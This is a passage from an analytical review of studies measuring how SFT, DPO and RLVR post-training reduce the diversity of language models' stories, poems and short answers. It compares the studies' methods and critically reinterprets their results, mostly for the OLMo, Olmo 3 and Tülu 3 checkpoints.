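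If a piece of nonsense at 20 replaces the story at 4.2, its nearest neighbour is at 4.1, so its sphere has a radius of 15.9 and includes the human stories at 6 and 8. Recall triples to 0.6, although the model has written nothing like either human story. *Rarity Score* (2022) warns about this effect of isolated samples. Base models produce more stray text than chat models, so their recall may be somewhat inflated. The problem should matter less when comparing SFT with DPO, since both checkpoints mostly write fluent stories.

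The second pooled measure, MAUVE, sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares the proportions of human and model stories in each. A higher score means the two collections are more alike. Bad writing can lower the score as easily as repetition can, so MAUVE alone can't show that variety was lost. But precision was higher in the finished models than in the base models, so bad writing is an unlikely explanation.

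Recall and MAUVE both fell much more at DPO than at SFT. The researchers show these results only in charts, without printed values, so the exact difference is hard to determine. They conclude that training on human preferences is particularly harmful to diversity. "Human" is misleading for OLMo 2, because Ettinger and colleagues explain that its preference data came from a language model judging other models' responses. The data therefore reflected human preferences only indirectly, if at all.

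A different measure shows the largest drop in diversity at SFT for the same OLMo 2 checkpoints. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) sampled ten responses to each of a set of general instructions. It measured how poorly a separate base model predicted one response given the other nine, then lowered the score for implausible text. The average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR, so SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop. But the responses were at most 100 tokens long, and few of the prompts called for stories. The base model also received only the instruction, with no opening to continue, so some of its diversity probably came from drifting from the instruction.

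### Finishing other people's stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the models much more to work from. They took human stories from three sources:

- 3,023 stories that the New Yorker published between 1945 and 2019
- 230 stories from Tell Me a Story, which 28 recruited writers produced in guided workshops
- 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish

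They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had each checkpoint write five continuations, at a fairly high temperature of 1.2. The rest of the original story served as the human comparison.

Li and colleagues cite the OLMo 2 report for their 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but the models they name are from Olmo 3 and its 3.1 update. The step from base to SFT therefore includes two rounds of SFT, first the reasoning branch's and then the Instruct branch's, each on more than two million examples. The preference data is also unusual. According to Ettinger and colleagues, a large Qwen model generated many of the preferred responses and a very small one generated the rejected ones, while a GPT model judged other pairs.

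The main results are for the New Yorker stories:

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-jump variation | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Shortfall from human | | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
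| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Topic-jump variation measures how unevenly a story moves from sentence to sentence. Li and colleagues embedded each sentence, measured its distance from the next one, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The score is high when a story stays on one subject for a while and then cuts to another, and low when it moves on by the same amount with every sentence.

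The final model's average jump is slightly larger than that of human writers (1.167 against 1.133), but its jumps are more alike in size. Li and colleagues also shuffled the sentences within each continuation to see how much of the variation depended on sentence order. Shuffling lowered the human score by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005. People evidently arrange their sentences so that runs of small jumps alternate with large ones, and the final model does this much less.

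The 8% shortfall at the base stage is less convincing. When stories were cut at 40%, the base model scored 0.106, almost the same as the human score of 0.107. When they were cut at 90%, leaving only a short ending to write, the base model scored 0.075 and the SFT and DPO checkpoints both scored 0.078. So post-training caused no further flattening on short endings, while nearly all of the flattening on long continuations came after pretraining.

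### Anger, surprise and neutral prose

A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which Li and colleagues grouped into families. The "conflict" family, which covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, fell far below the human level at SFT. Surprise and curiosity were still above the human level after SFT and dropped below it only at DPO. Other emotions did not decline. Sadness and loss rose from 9.0% of sentences after SFT to 10.9% in the final model, compared with 8.6% in the human text.

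The base model's 46.7% for conflict, the most striking figure in these results, comes only from the New Yorker stories. The base model scored 12.2% on the workshop stories, against 11.2% for people, and 9.7% on StoryStar, against 9.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged genres are overrepresented in web text, but that should raise the base model's score on all three sources. Its New Yorker continuations also averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human text. It seems more likely that the model's prose was breaking down on these stories, perhaps because of the high temperature, and that the classifier was labeling incoherent text.

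In the other two sources, which give a better idea of the size of the change, conflict fell by roughly half between the base model and the final one, from 12.2% to 5.9% in one and from 9.7% to 5.2% in the other.

Fewer angry sentences also may not mean less variety. The full New Yorker data has seven emotion families, counting neutral and a leftover category. The calculation behind the Vendi score converts their shares into an effective number of families, which is 6.0 for the human text, 3.6 for the base model, 5.5 after SFT and 5.2 after RLVR. By this count the base model had the narrowest emotional range, because nearly half of its sentences were labelled as conflict. Post-training clearly made the fiction calmer, but there is only weak evidence that it narrowed the mix of emotions.

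The classifier makes many mistakes and finds only about half of the sentences that express conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such errors can only hide differences between human and model text. This holds if the classifier makes the same errors on both kinds of text, but they tested it on human literary prose, not on the models' continuations.

### Three kinds of fiction become one

Among the human stories, New Yorker fiction has much more conflict and surprise than the other two sources, and a very different style. Most of these differences disappear in the final model's continuations. The gap between the sources with the most and the least conflict and surprise shrank from 17.8 percentage points in human text to 3.3. On a measure of stylistic distance where zero means no difference, the largest gap between sources fell from 0.61 to 0.01. The post-trained checkpoints had explicit instructions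 to keep the tone, style and voice of the story they were continuing.

This is a loss of across-prompt diversity, since a New Yorker story and a hobbyist's story now lead to much the same prose. The results for the separate stages suggest that DPO completed most of it:

| Gap between highest and lowest source | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-jump variation | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
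| Conflict plus surprise, percentage points | 17.8 | 45.8 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The model still varied its writing somewhat by source after SFT, but hardly at all after DPO. The large fall between base and SFT in the second row comes mostly from the same odd New Yorker result.

### The stage to blame depends on the measure

The disagreement about stages is sharper in the style results. Li and colleagues used an embedding model trained to capture how a sentence is written and ignore what it is about. They averaged the sentence vectors in each continuation, then measured how much these averages varied.

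Variance across stories fell from 6.03 times the human level in the base model to 0.84 times after SFT and 0.49 times after DPO, so SFT accounts for 94% of the fall between base and DPO. Li and colleagues also measured the variance among the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote for the same opening. This was 0.83 times the base model's level after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR, so DPO accounts for nearly three quarters of the fall between base and DPO. Both comparisons use the same models, embeddings and continuations.

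Both results could be right, though they are not equally well supported. A base model's style may vary widely from one story to the next, and SFT may make it more consistent. The SFT model could still finish a given story in several ways, and DPO could then narrow that range.

The result for a single opening is well supported at DPO. Length could explain part of the drop in variance, because an average over more sentences is less noisy, and DPO continuations of New Yorker stories had about 43 sentences, compared with 32 after SFT. But even if all of the variance were noise of this kind, the extra sentences would reduce it only from 0.83 after SFT to about 0.62, and the measured value was 0.37. The small loss at SFT is much more doubtful. Base continuations had only about 12 sentences, so noise probably inflates the starting value. The average distance between pairs of continuations also rose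 by 14% at SFT, before falling well below the base level at DPO.

The result across stories has a problem with its starting point. When Li and colleagues recalculated it using eight sentences per continuation, the base model's variance dropped from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level. SFT still brought the largest fall, to 0.44. But three other base models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had only 0.39 to 0.47 times the human variance on the same kind of story. The enormous sprawl that SFT removed seems to be peculiar to the Olmo base model under these conditions. Across those three families and the three sources, instruction-tuned models had *more* variance in style than their base models in four of nine cases. (Topic-jump variation and the share of conflict and surprise fell in all nine.)

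This also helps explain why *Mind the Gap* points to DPO even though its recall and MAUVE scores pool different prompts. Nonsense raises variance, but recall is meant to rise only when the model covers more of what people write. If SFT mainly removes text that no person would have written, variance should fall steeply and recall much less.

### When the prompt changes along with the training

In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the base model received only the story so far. The SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints received it inside a chat template, with instructions to finish the story in the same style and in about a given number of words. The step from base to SFT therefore changed the prompt as well as the model, but the prompt stayed the same in the later steps.

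To separate the two changes, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. These are the resulting variances in style across stories, again with the human level at 1. They use matched sets of stories, so the New Yorker values differ from the earlier ones:

| Source | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
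| Tell Me a Story | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For the New Yorker stories, a few lines of instruction removed most of the variance without any training. Starting from the instructed base model, SFT and DPO each removed another 0.18. In the StoryStar results, contrary to the headline finding, variance rose at SFT and then fell by more than three quarters at DPO. When the prompts match, only the workshop stories lose more variance at SFT than at DPO, and both losses are modest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the New Yorker drop at SFT combines the effects of the prompt and of training, but their table supports the stronger conclusion that most of the drop comes from the prompt.

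Topic-jump variation followed a different pattern, falling more at SFT than at DPO for all three sources when the base model was given the instruction. On New Yorker stories, the base model scored 0.100, almost exactly the human level of 0.101 in this sample. SFT lowered the score to 0.086 and DPO to 0.079. This is the best evidence in the study that SFT itself flattens fiction, although it concerns the rhythm within a story more than the differences between stories. However, on the longest New Yorker continuations, with no instruction for the base model, DPO lowered the variation by twice as much as SFT.

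The control is imperfect because the base model saw the instruction as ordinary text, without the chat template, and has had much less training in following instructions. *Mind the Gap* gave finished models the base model's plain prompt, and they were still less diverse than the base models. Prompt format can therefore explain part of the difference, but training also reduces diversity.

### Flattening or good editing

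Li and colleagues raise the objection that post-training may simply edit the base model's drafts, since editors also cut melodrama and smooth out erratic prose. They give two replies.

Li and colleagues first reply that post-training overshoots. Cutting the base model's share of conflict sentences from 46.7% to the human 20% would be an improvement, but the final model ends at 7.7%. The same overshoot appears in the other two sources, where the base model had no great excess to correct. Li and colleagues also claim that the final model ends up farther from human writing than the base model was. In their New Yorker data, this is true only of neutral sentences, and by less than one percentage point. The final model is closer to human writing on conflict and surprise.

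The second reply is that New Yorker stories are professionally edited, and the models move away from them. Between the base and final models, the stylistic distance from the magazine's fiction rose from 0.25 to 0.52, while the distance from the workshop stories fell from 0.09 to 0.02. This shows that post-training doesn't lead to the New Yorker's kind of editing. But the workshop writers also revised their drafts after feedback, and a leader had to approve each story, so the models could be moving towards a more ordinary kind of edited prose.

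In one workshop story, friends are drinking in a pub and planning to take cabs home, and in the next sentence it is election day. The final model's version stays in the pub, where the friends go on planning a street party. An abrupt cut like the one in the workshop story is a deliberate technique, and a good editor would probably leave it in. In pairs with large differences in topic-jump variation, Li and colleagues repeatedly found that the person cut straight to the next event while the model wrote a transition. They selected these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show how common it is.

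Editing is a reasonable description of part of the change from base to SFT, where training removes incoherent text along with any good variety. It explains the change from SFT to DPO much less well. The SFT model already wrote mostly readable continuations, and DPO made the five continuations of a single opening much more alike in style, whereas an editor can improve five drafts without making them sound the same. No one has tested whether readers of these continuations notice or mind the similarity. Li and colleagues didn't ask any readers, and they make no claim about the quality of the stories.

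## Poems and short open-ended prompts at each stage

Li and colleagues did not ask readers to judge their stories, but in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had people rate poems. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four models built on it: Meta's chat model and the Tülu 3 checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. People rated poems only from the base model, Meta's chat model and the final Tülu 3 checkpoint, so the ratings show how post-training as a whole affected the poems, but not the effect of each stage.

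### Original poems and pleasant poems

The task was a four-line poem on an everyday topic. West and Potts gave the 70-billion-parameter models a plain request and sampled until they had 20 poems of the right length from each. For each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones) they then took five random poems per model. Online raters saw two poems at a time and chose the more original one. In separate tasks, raters chose the more pleasant poem, or simply the one they preferred. Each topic and question got 60 comparisons, which a statistical model converted into a ranking of the fifteen poems. These are the numbers of first places:

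| | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If all the poems were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about once in 81 tries. But people mostly didn't like its poems, which had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

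Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so the exact rankings are noisy. The raters also didn't judge how much one model's poems differed from each other, which is separate from originality. The sample poems on coffee and sleep that West and Potts print give some idea of this variation. Three of the five coffee poems by Meta's chat model open with "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems start with "Softly". All ten are in rhymed couplets, as early reports about ChatGPT would suggest. Seven of Tülu's ten poems start with "In". No two base-model poems on the same topic share an opening, and about half don't rhyme.

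This sameness may have helped the base model win. Ten of the fifteen poems in each contest came from finished models that sound fairly similar, so a poem could seem original just by sounding different. The winning poem about sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which may seem unoriginal to someone who reads a lot of nineteenth-century verse.

### Three numbers for poems

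*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the only stage-by-stage scores for poems. The paper is mainly about a prompting method for recovering variety, but it includes a side experiment in which the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoints continued poems from the website PoemHunter, using ordinary prompts. The paper usually uses 30 continuations for each of 100 poems. The score is the average embedding distance between continuations, as a percentage.

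The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT checkpoint 20.8% and the DPO checkpoint 10.8%. Zhang and colleagues plot the score after RLVR but don't give the exact number.

Measured in percentage points, SFT accounts for 71% of the fall in diversity from base to DPO. The two stages are much closer in proportional terms, with SFT removing 54% of the base model's diversity and DPO removing 48% of what was left. Both stages matter by either measure, which agrees with the story results in *Mind the Gap*. *Mind the Gap* also concludes that DPO causes most of the loss, which is harder to reconcile with these figures, but that conclusion rested on pooled comparisons with human stories, which measure something different.

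The drop at DPO is better established than the drop at SFT, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints are both chat models that mostly write fluent verse, while the base model's score may again include some drift. Still, the SFT drop is large enough to pose a problem for the paper's main argument. Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, but most of the measured loss came before Tülu's training used any preference data.

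Tülu's score after DPO isn't unusual. With the same kind of prompt, the finished models in the paper's main experiments, which include versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, had average embedding scores of 11.4% for poems, 22.2% for stories and 30.0% for jokes. People who compared pairs of outputs also found the stories more varied than the poems, rating them 2.74 and 1.90 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). But they rated the jokes lowest, at 1.83, even though jokes had the highest embedding score. The raters had different instructions for each type (style for poems, plot for stories, setup and punchline for jokes), which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, it is a reason to be careful with embedding scores for poems that no reader has checked, including the three Tülu scores.

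The controlled evidence on poems at each stage consists of three reported scores from one series of checkpoints, with one training run per stage. West and Potts's reader ratings cover the same model family, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. The only other evidence so far on how poetry differs by stage is Gwern's impression of OpenAI's models.

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 finished open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Two haiku on the same subject by the same model shared an average of 15.9% of their distinct content words, compared with 8.2% for two couplets, so a result for four-line poems may not hold for haiku or free verse.

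All 16 models had finished post-training, so this collection can't show at which stage the repetition began. But two of them are Olmo models, whose earlier checkpoints are public, and Matthews and Hamilton have released their prompts. Running the same prompts on the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints could identify the stage and would take fairly little compute.

### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

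For shorter outputs, West and Potts report results for every stage. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, all four post-trained models favored 7 and deviated from an even spread roughly ten or more times as much as the base model. The SFT checkpoint deviated the least of the four.

They also had the models play 500 games of rock paper scissors, with ten rounds each, and a version of hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities for its next move and always played against the most likely one. A predictable player loses badly to such an opponent. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

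| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| RLVR | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

In rock paper scissors, DPO lowered the models' scores by at least twice as many points as SFT did. In hide and seek, SFT lowered them more than DPO did, by 52 points versus 32 for the smaller model and 45 versus 36 for the larger. RLVR changed little in either game, as with stories. The most harmful stage therefore differed between two very similar games played by the same checkpoints in the same study. Like the random-integer tests of 2023, these games measure only how predictable a single word is, so neither ranking is a good guide to how each stage affects poems.

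### Predicting the tenth response from the other nine

For prompts that call for a sentence or a paragraph, the best evidence is the OLMo 2 comparison by Khoriaty and colleagues, introduced with the story results. Their measure uses prediction rather than embeddings. If ten responses are alike, a model given nine of them should predict the tenth easily.

The calculation has three steps. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, first reads the prompt and the responses in sequence. For the k-th response rₖ to a prompt p, its surprise in bits per byte of text is:

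aₖ = −log₂ P(rₖ | p, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁) / (length of rₖ in bytes)

The order of the responses is arbitrary, so the researchers average over 25 random orders and keep the last value, a₁₀. On its own, this value would reward gibberish, which stays surprising however much of it the model has read. The second step therefore scores each response without the others. If h is the average surprise per byte in that case, the coherence is C = 2⁻ʰ, which shrinks as the text becomes less plausible. The third step multiplies the two:

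D = C × a₁₀

Suppose each response takes 1 bit per byte to encode on its own, so C is 0.5. If the tenth still takes 0.9 bits per byte given the other nine, D is 0.45. If it takes only 0.3, because the model can use the pattern in the other nine to predict it, D is 0.15. When the other responses don't help predict the tenth, a₁₀ equals h, and D can't exceed about 0.53 for any h.

The researchers preregistered predictions that diversity would be higher in the OLMo 2 7B base model than after SFT, higher after SFT than after DPO, and higher in the base model than after RLVR. They left the step from DPO to RLVR as an open question. They report that all three predictions held, after correcting for multiple tests, on both the general AlpacaEval instructions already discussed and prompts from NoveltyBench, which tests whether models can give meaningfully different answers to the same prompt. On NoveltyBench,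 average diversity fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.369 after SFT, 0.312 after DPO and 0.303 after RLVR, so SFT accounted for 63% of the fall and DPO for 32%.

The predictions were about whether each stage lowers diversity, and the evidence on that is good. They did not cover which stage lowers it more, and there are reasons to doubt the size of the SFT drop. The base model's average of 0.481 is close to the ceiling of 0.53, so its responses to a prompt had almost nothing in common, probably in part because they drifted from the instruction. The coherence term should penalize drift into nonsense but doesn't do so reliably. In a test on artificial examples, Qwen2.5-3B gave sets of scrambled text a higher score (0.29) than coherent sets with several distinct kinds of response (0.19).

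Length is another limitation. To make the stages comparable, Khoriaty and colleagues cut all the responses to a prompt to the same number of bytes and dropped the prompts where this left fewer than 50 bytes. That removed 50 of the 200 AlpacaEval prompts and 61 of the 100 NoveltyBench prompts. For some of the remaining prompts, the score may cover little more than an opening sentence, where chat models are most formulaic, so it is weak evidence of whether two stories would have ended the same way.

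### The claim that SFT preserves diversity

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) appears to contradict all of these findings. It concludes that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it, with 40% to 79% of questions getting what amounts to a single answer after post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites this conclusion and summarizes it fairly. But the measurements behind it are much less clear, and they don't involve fiction.

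The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers to each and put two answers in the same cluster if they shared at least 40% of their distinct pairs of adjacent characters. More clusters mean more varied answers, up to a maximum of ten. Liu compared the stages on 200 questions, using two series of models: Zephyr, which other developers built from Mistral 7B, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3.

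| | Base | SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (SFT, DPO): questions with one cluster | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr: average number of clusters | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO, RLVR): questions with one cluster | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3: average number of clusters | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

The case against DPO rests mainly on the first row, where 1.5% and 4.0% correspond to three and eight questions. The average number of clusters uses all 200 questions, and by that measure SFT and DPO narrowed Zephyr's answers by almost exactly the same amount. In Tülu 3, SFT lowered the average and the later stages reversed most of that drop. Liu acknowledges that both of Zephyr's stages reduced diversity significantly, but omits this from the headline conclusion.

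The 40% and 79% come from a third model, the finished Qwen3-14B, with two ways of clustering its answers. Qwen's developers haven't published an SFT-only checkpoint of it, so those figures can't be attributed to DPO or any other stage. They also depend heavily on answer length. On 50 of the questions, raising the answer limit from 40 tokens to 200 cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster from 32% to 8%.

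The same paper's measurements of next-token entropy are better evidence for blaming DPO. Average entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats at SFT, a drop of 10%, and then to 0.776 nats at DPO, a drop of 26%. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) DPO therefore narrowed the choice of the next token more than SFT did, even though the two stages reduced the number of different answers in Zephyr about equally.

None of this supports a general rule that SFT preserves diversity. Besides the 62% loss at SFT in Olmo 3's Think branch, Karouzos and colleagues found a 38% loss in its Instruct branch. The task matters too. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 gave nearly as many different answers to factual questions as its base model did, while the 70-billion-parameter version had lost three quarters of its variety in poems by the end of DPO. The models and measures differ, so the two results aren't strictly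 comparable. But unlike poems, factual questions such as those in TruthfulQA usually have one right answer, so results on them are a poor basis for claims about which stage narrows fiction.

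## The same recipe on different data, and training for reasoning

Each stage comparison so far followed a model through a single sequence of training data, so the method and the data changed together. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate their effects by comparing three training paths that start from the same Olmo 3 base model. One path teaches the model to reason at length before answering, so the study also provides the most detailed evidence on how training for reasoning affects stories.

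### Three lines from one base model

They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model, and the others belong to three lines:

- **Think** (three checkpoints). SFT used about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces, the working-out that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote these traces. (Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation.) DPO followed on about 200,000 preference pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts, without a KL penalty.
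- **Instruct** (three checkpoints). SFT used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from a wider range of models. DPO used about 260,000 pairs, including longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. The last stage was the same kind of RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints). The Allen Institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO. Four checkpoints had different rewards, for mathematics, code, instruction-following and a general mix. Two more had longer training on mathematics or code.

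Each checkpoint wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic to news summaries to stories. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers deleted the reasoning traces before scoring the responses, so the results cover only the final answers.

These are the average changes in SBERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
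|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine which stage the loss occurs in. In their account, Think collapsed at SFT because two teachers gave it a narrow set of responses to imitate, while Instruct's broader data delayed its collapse until DPO. The table fits their account of Think but not of Instruct, which lost more at SFT than at DPO on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories.

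### On stories, the two lines look much the same

The average over 15 tasks hides how similar Think and Instruct are on fiction. The story prompts came from WritingPrompts, and gpt-4.1-mini judged whether each checkpoint's stories were better than the base model's:

| | SBERT distance | Vendi score | EAD | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 | |
| Think: SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
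| Think: DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think: RLVR | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct: SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct: DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct: RLVR | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (range of six) | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49.2–54.6% |

By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model amount to about seven different ones, and 16 from either finished model amount to fewer than three. Think lost 56% of the base model's distance at SFT, 6% at DPO and 1% at RLVR. Instruct lost 49%, 9% and 4% at the same stages.

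General instructions, conversations on contested topics, and difficult requests from real users also leave a model free to answer in many ways. Averaged over these three tasks and the stories, distance after SFT was 60% below the base model's in Think and 56% below it in Instruct. DPO removed less than a tenth of the base model's distance in either line. The contrast between the lines comes mainly from summaries, mathematics, code and factual questions, so it would be a mistake to apply it to fiction.

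In both lines, EAD tripled between the base model and SFT and rose only a little more at DPO. Most of the gain in varied wording therefore came at SFT, as did most of the loss in varied content.

Most of the improvement in quality came at SFT too, which makes the loss hard to interpret. SFT brought in a checkpoint whose stories beat the base model's 93% to 97% of the time, and Karouzos and colleagues have no way to measure how varied the base model's *good* stories were. The later losses are smaller but harder to put down to the removal of bad stories. Between SFT and the end of training, Think's distance fell by another 17% and Instruct's by 27%, while the win rates moved by a few points at most. (A win rate near 100% can't register much further improvement, so this isn't conclusive.)

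### What Instruct inherited from Think

Since Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, the true sequence of distances for stories is:

0.540 (base) → 0.240 (Think SFT) → 0.276 (Instruct SFT) → 0.225 (DPO) → 0.202 (RLVR)

The 49% loss at Instruct SFT is therefore the net result of a 56% loss and a small recovery. Nobody knows how varied the stories would be if the institute had trained the base model on the Instruct data alone. Measuring from where Instruct started does support the claim about DPO in a sense, since DPO is then the first step that lowers its average diversity. But by that measure the Instruct SFT data caused no loss, and the narrowness of the Instruct line came from Think.

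Karouzos and colleagues estimate that the second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the diversity lost in the first, and they suggest this was because its data came from a wider range of sources. It restored 12% for stories, but reduced diversity slightly further for the requests from real users.

Some of the larger recoveries came with much worse writing. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the distance between summaries rose from 0.083 after Think SFT to 0.223 after Instruct SFT, but the share of summaries that beat a reference summary fell from 97.2% to 20.0%, well below the base model's 47.7%. DPO then raised the share to 95.4% and cut the distance to 0.075. So one of the study's largest drops in variety under DPO looks mostly like the repair of bad summaries. XSum, a second set of news summaries, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. For Reddit summaries, however,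 Instruct SFT produced more varied and better summaries than Think SFT.

The comparison also can't isolate the number of teachers. The two SFT runs differ in who wrote the responses, whether the responses include reasoning, which prompts the data cover and which checkpoint training started from. The preference data differ as well. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more than two teachers, which is sensible, but no run changed only the teachers. They also see the nearly identical final scores as a sign that the data affect the path to a diversity floor more than the floor itself. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate lines, because one line descends from the other.

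### Temperature may hide part of DPO's effect

D K and Hatzel compared stories from the same three Instruct checkpoints and found a marked change at DPO. They had a language model judge which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. When the reference came from the SFT checkpoint, the judge picked the candidate from that same checkpoint 66.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any model they tested. The rates were clearly higher for the DPO and RLVR checkpoints, whose stories also resembled each other's.

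Sampling temperature could explain some of the difference between the two studies. When D K and Hatzel raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the rate for the SFT checkpoint fell from 99.2% to 76.9% (with a different automatic judge), while the later checkpoints hardly changed. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, which probably makes the SFT checkpoint look more repetitive than it would at 1.0, so the loss at SFT looks larger and the loss at DPO smaller. *Mind the Gap*, which found DPO to be the more harmful stage, sampled at 1.0. The models and measures also differ, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but repeating the Olmo 3 comparison at 1.0 would be an easy way to test how much it matters.

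### Switching off the written reasoning

A reasoning model might write similar stories because it first plans them in similar ways. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each Think response, which made the model answer immediately. They report that this didn't restore diversity on any task at any stage, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

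For stories, that is nearly right. Without reasoning, the final model's distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245, about 13% of the way back to the base model. The researchers acknowledge this exception and suggest that reasoning imposes a story template. *R2-Write*, a 2026 study of reasoning in open-ended writing, reports that when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models reason about a writing task, they mostly set subgoals and check their work or reverse a decision much less than they do in mathematics. This gives the idea some support, because a model that rarely revises its plan could easily settle on the same one each time.

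For summaries, the researchers' own scores contradict the general claim:

| Final Think model | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Base distance | Wins with reasoning | Wins without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.353 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.279 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.451 | 96.0% | 73.9% |
| Stories | 0.199 | 0.245 | 0.540 | 97.3% | 93.3% |

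(The win rates for summaries are against reference summaries, and those for stories are against the base model.) On Reddit posts, removing the reasoning restored 84% of the lost distance. But the summaries also became much worse, so a large part of the restored variety may come from different mistakes. Stories kept most of their quality without reasoning but regained little variety.

Suppressing the traces also can't show what the model would have been like without training on them. That training has already changed its weights, and an empty reasoning block is an unusual input for a model that has learned to reason before every answer.

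D K and Hatzel ran a similar test on Qwen3, which lets users turn reasoning on or off. Their automatic judge matched a Qwen3 story with another from the same setting 89.8% of the time with reasoning on and 83.5% of the time with it off. For the larger Olmo 3.1 models, the Think and Instruct rates differed by less than four points, although the paper is inconsistent about which was higher. They concluded that reasoning has at best a mild effect on narrative diversity, which also fairly describes the Think result for stories.

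### Reinforcement learning on its own

The RL-Zero checkpoints kept 97% to 101% of the base model's story diversity and won only about half of their comparisons with it. The most likely reason for both results is that the training hardly changed the stories. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, none of the rewards was for creative writing. The preserved diversity therefore may not mean that RLVR is harmless to fiction.

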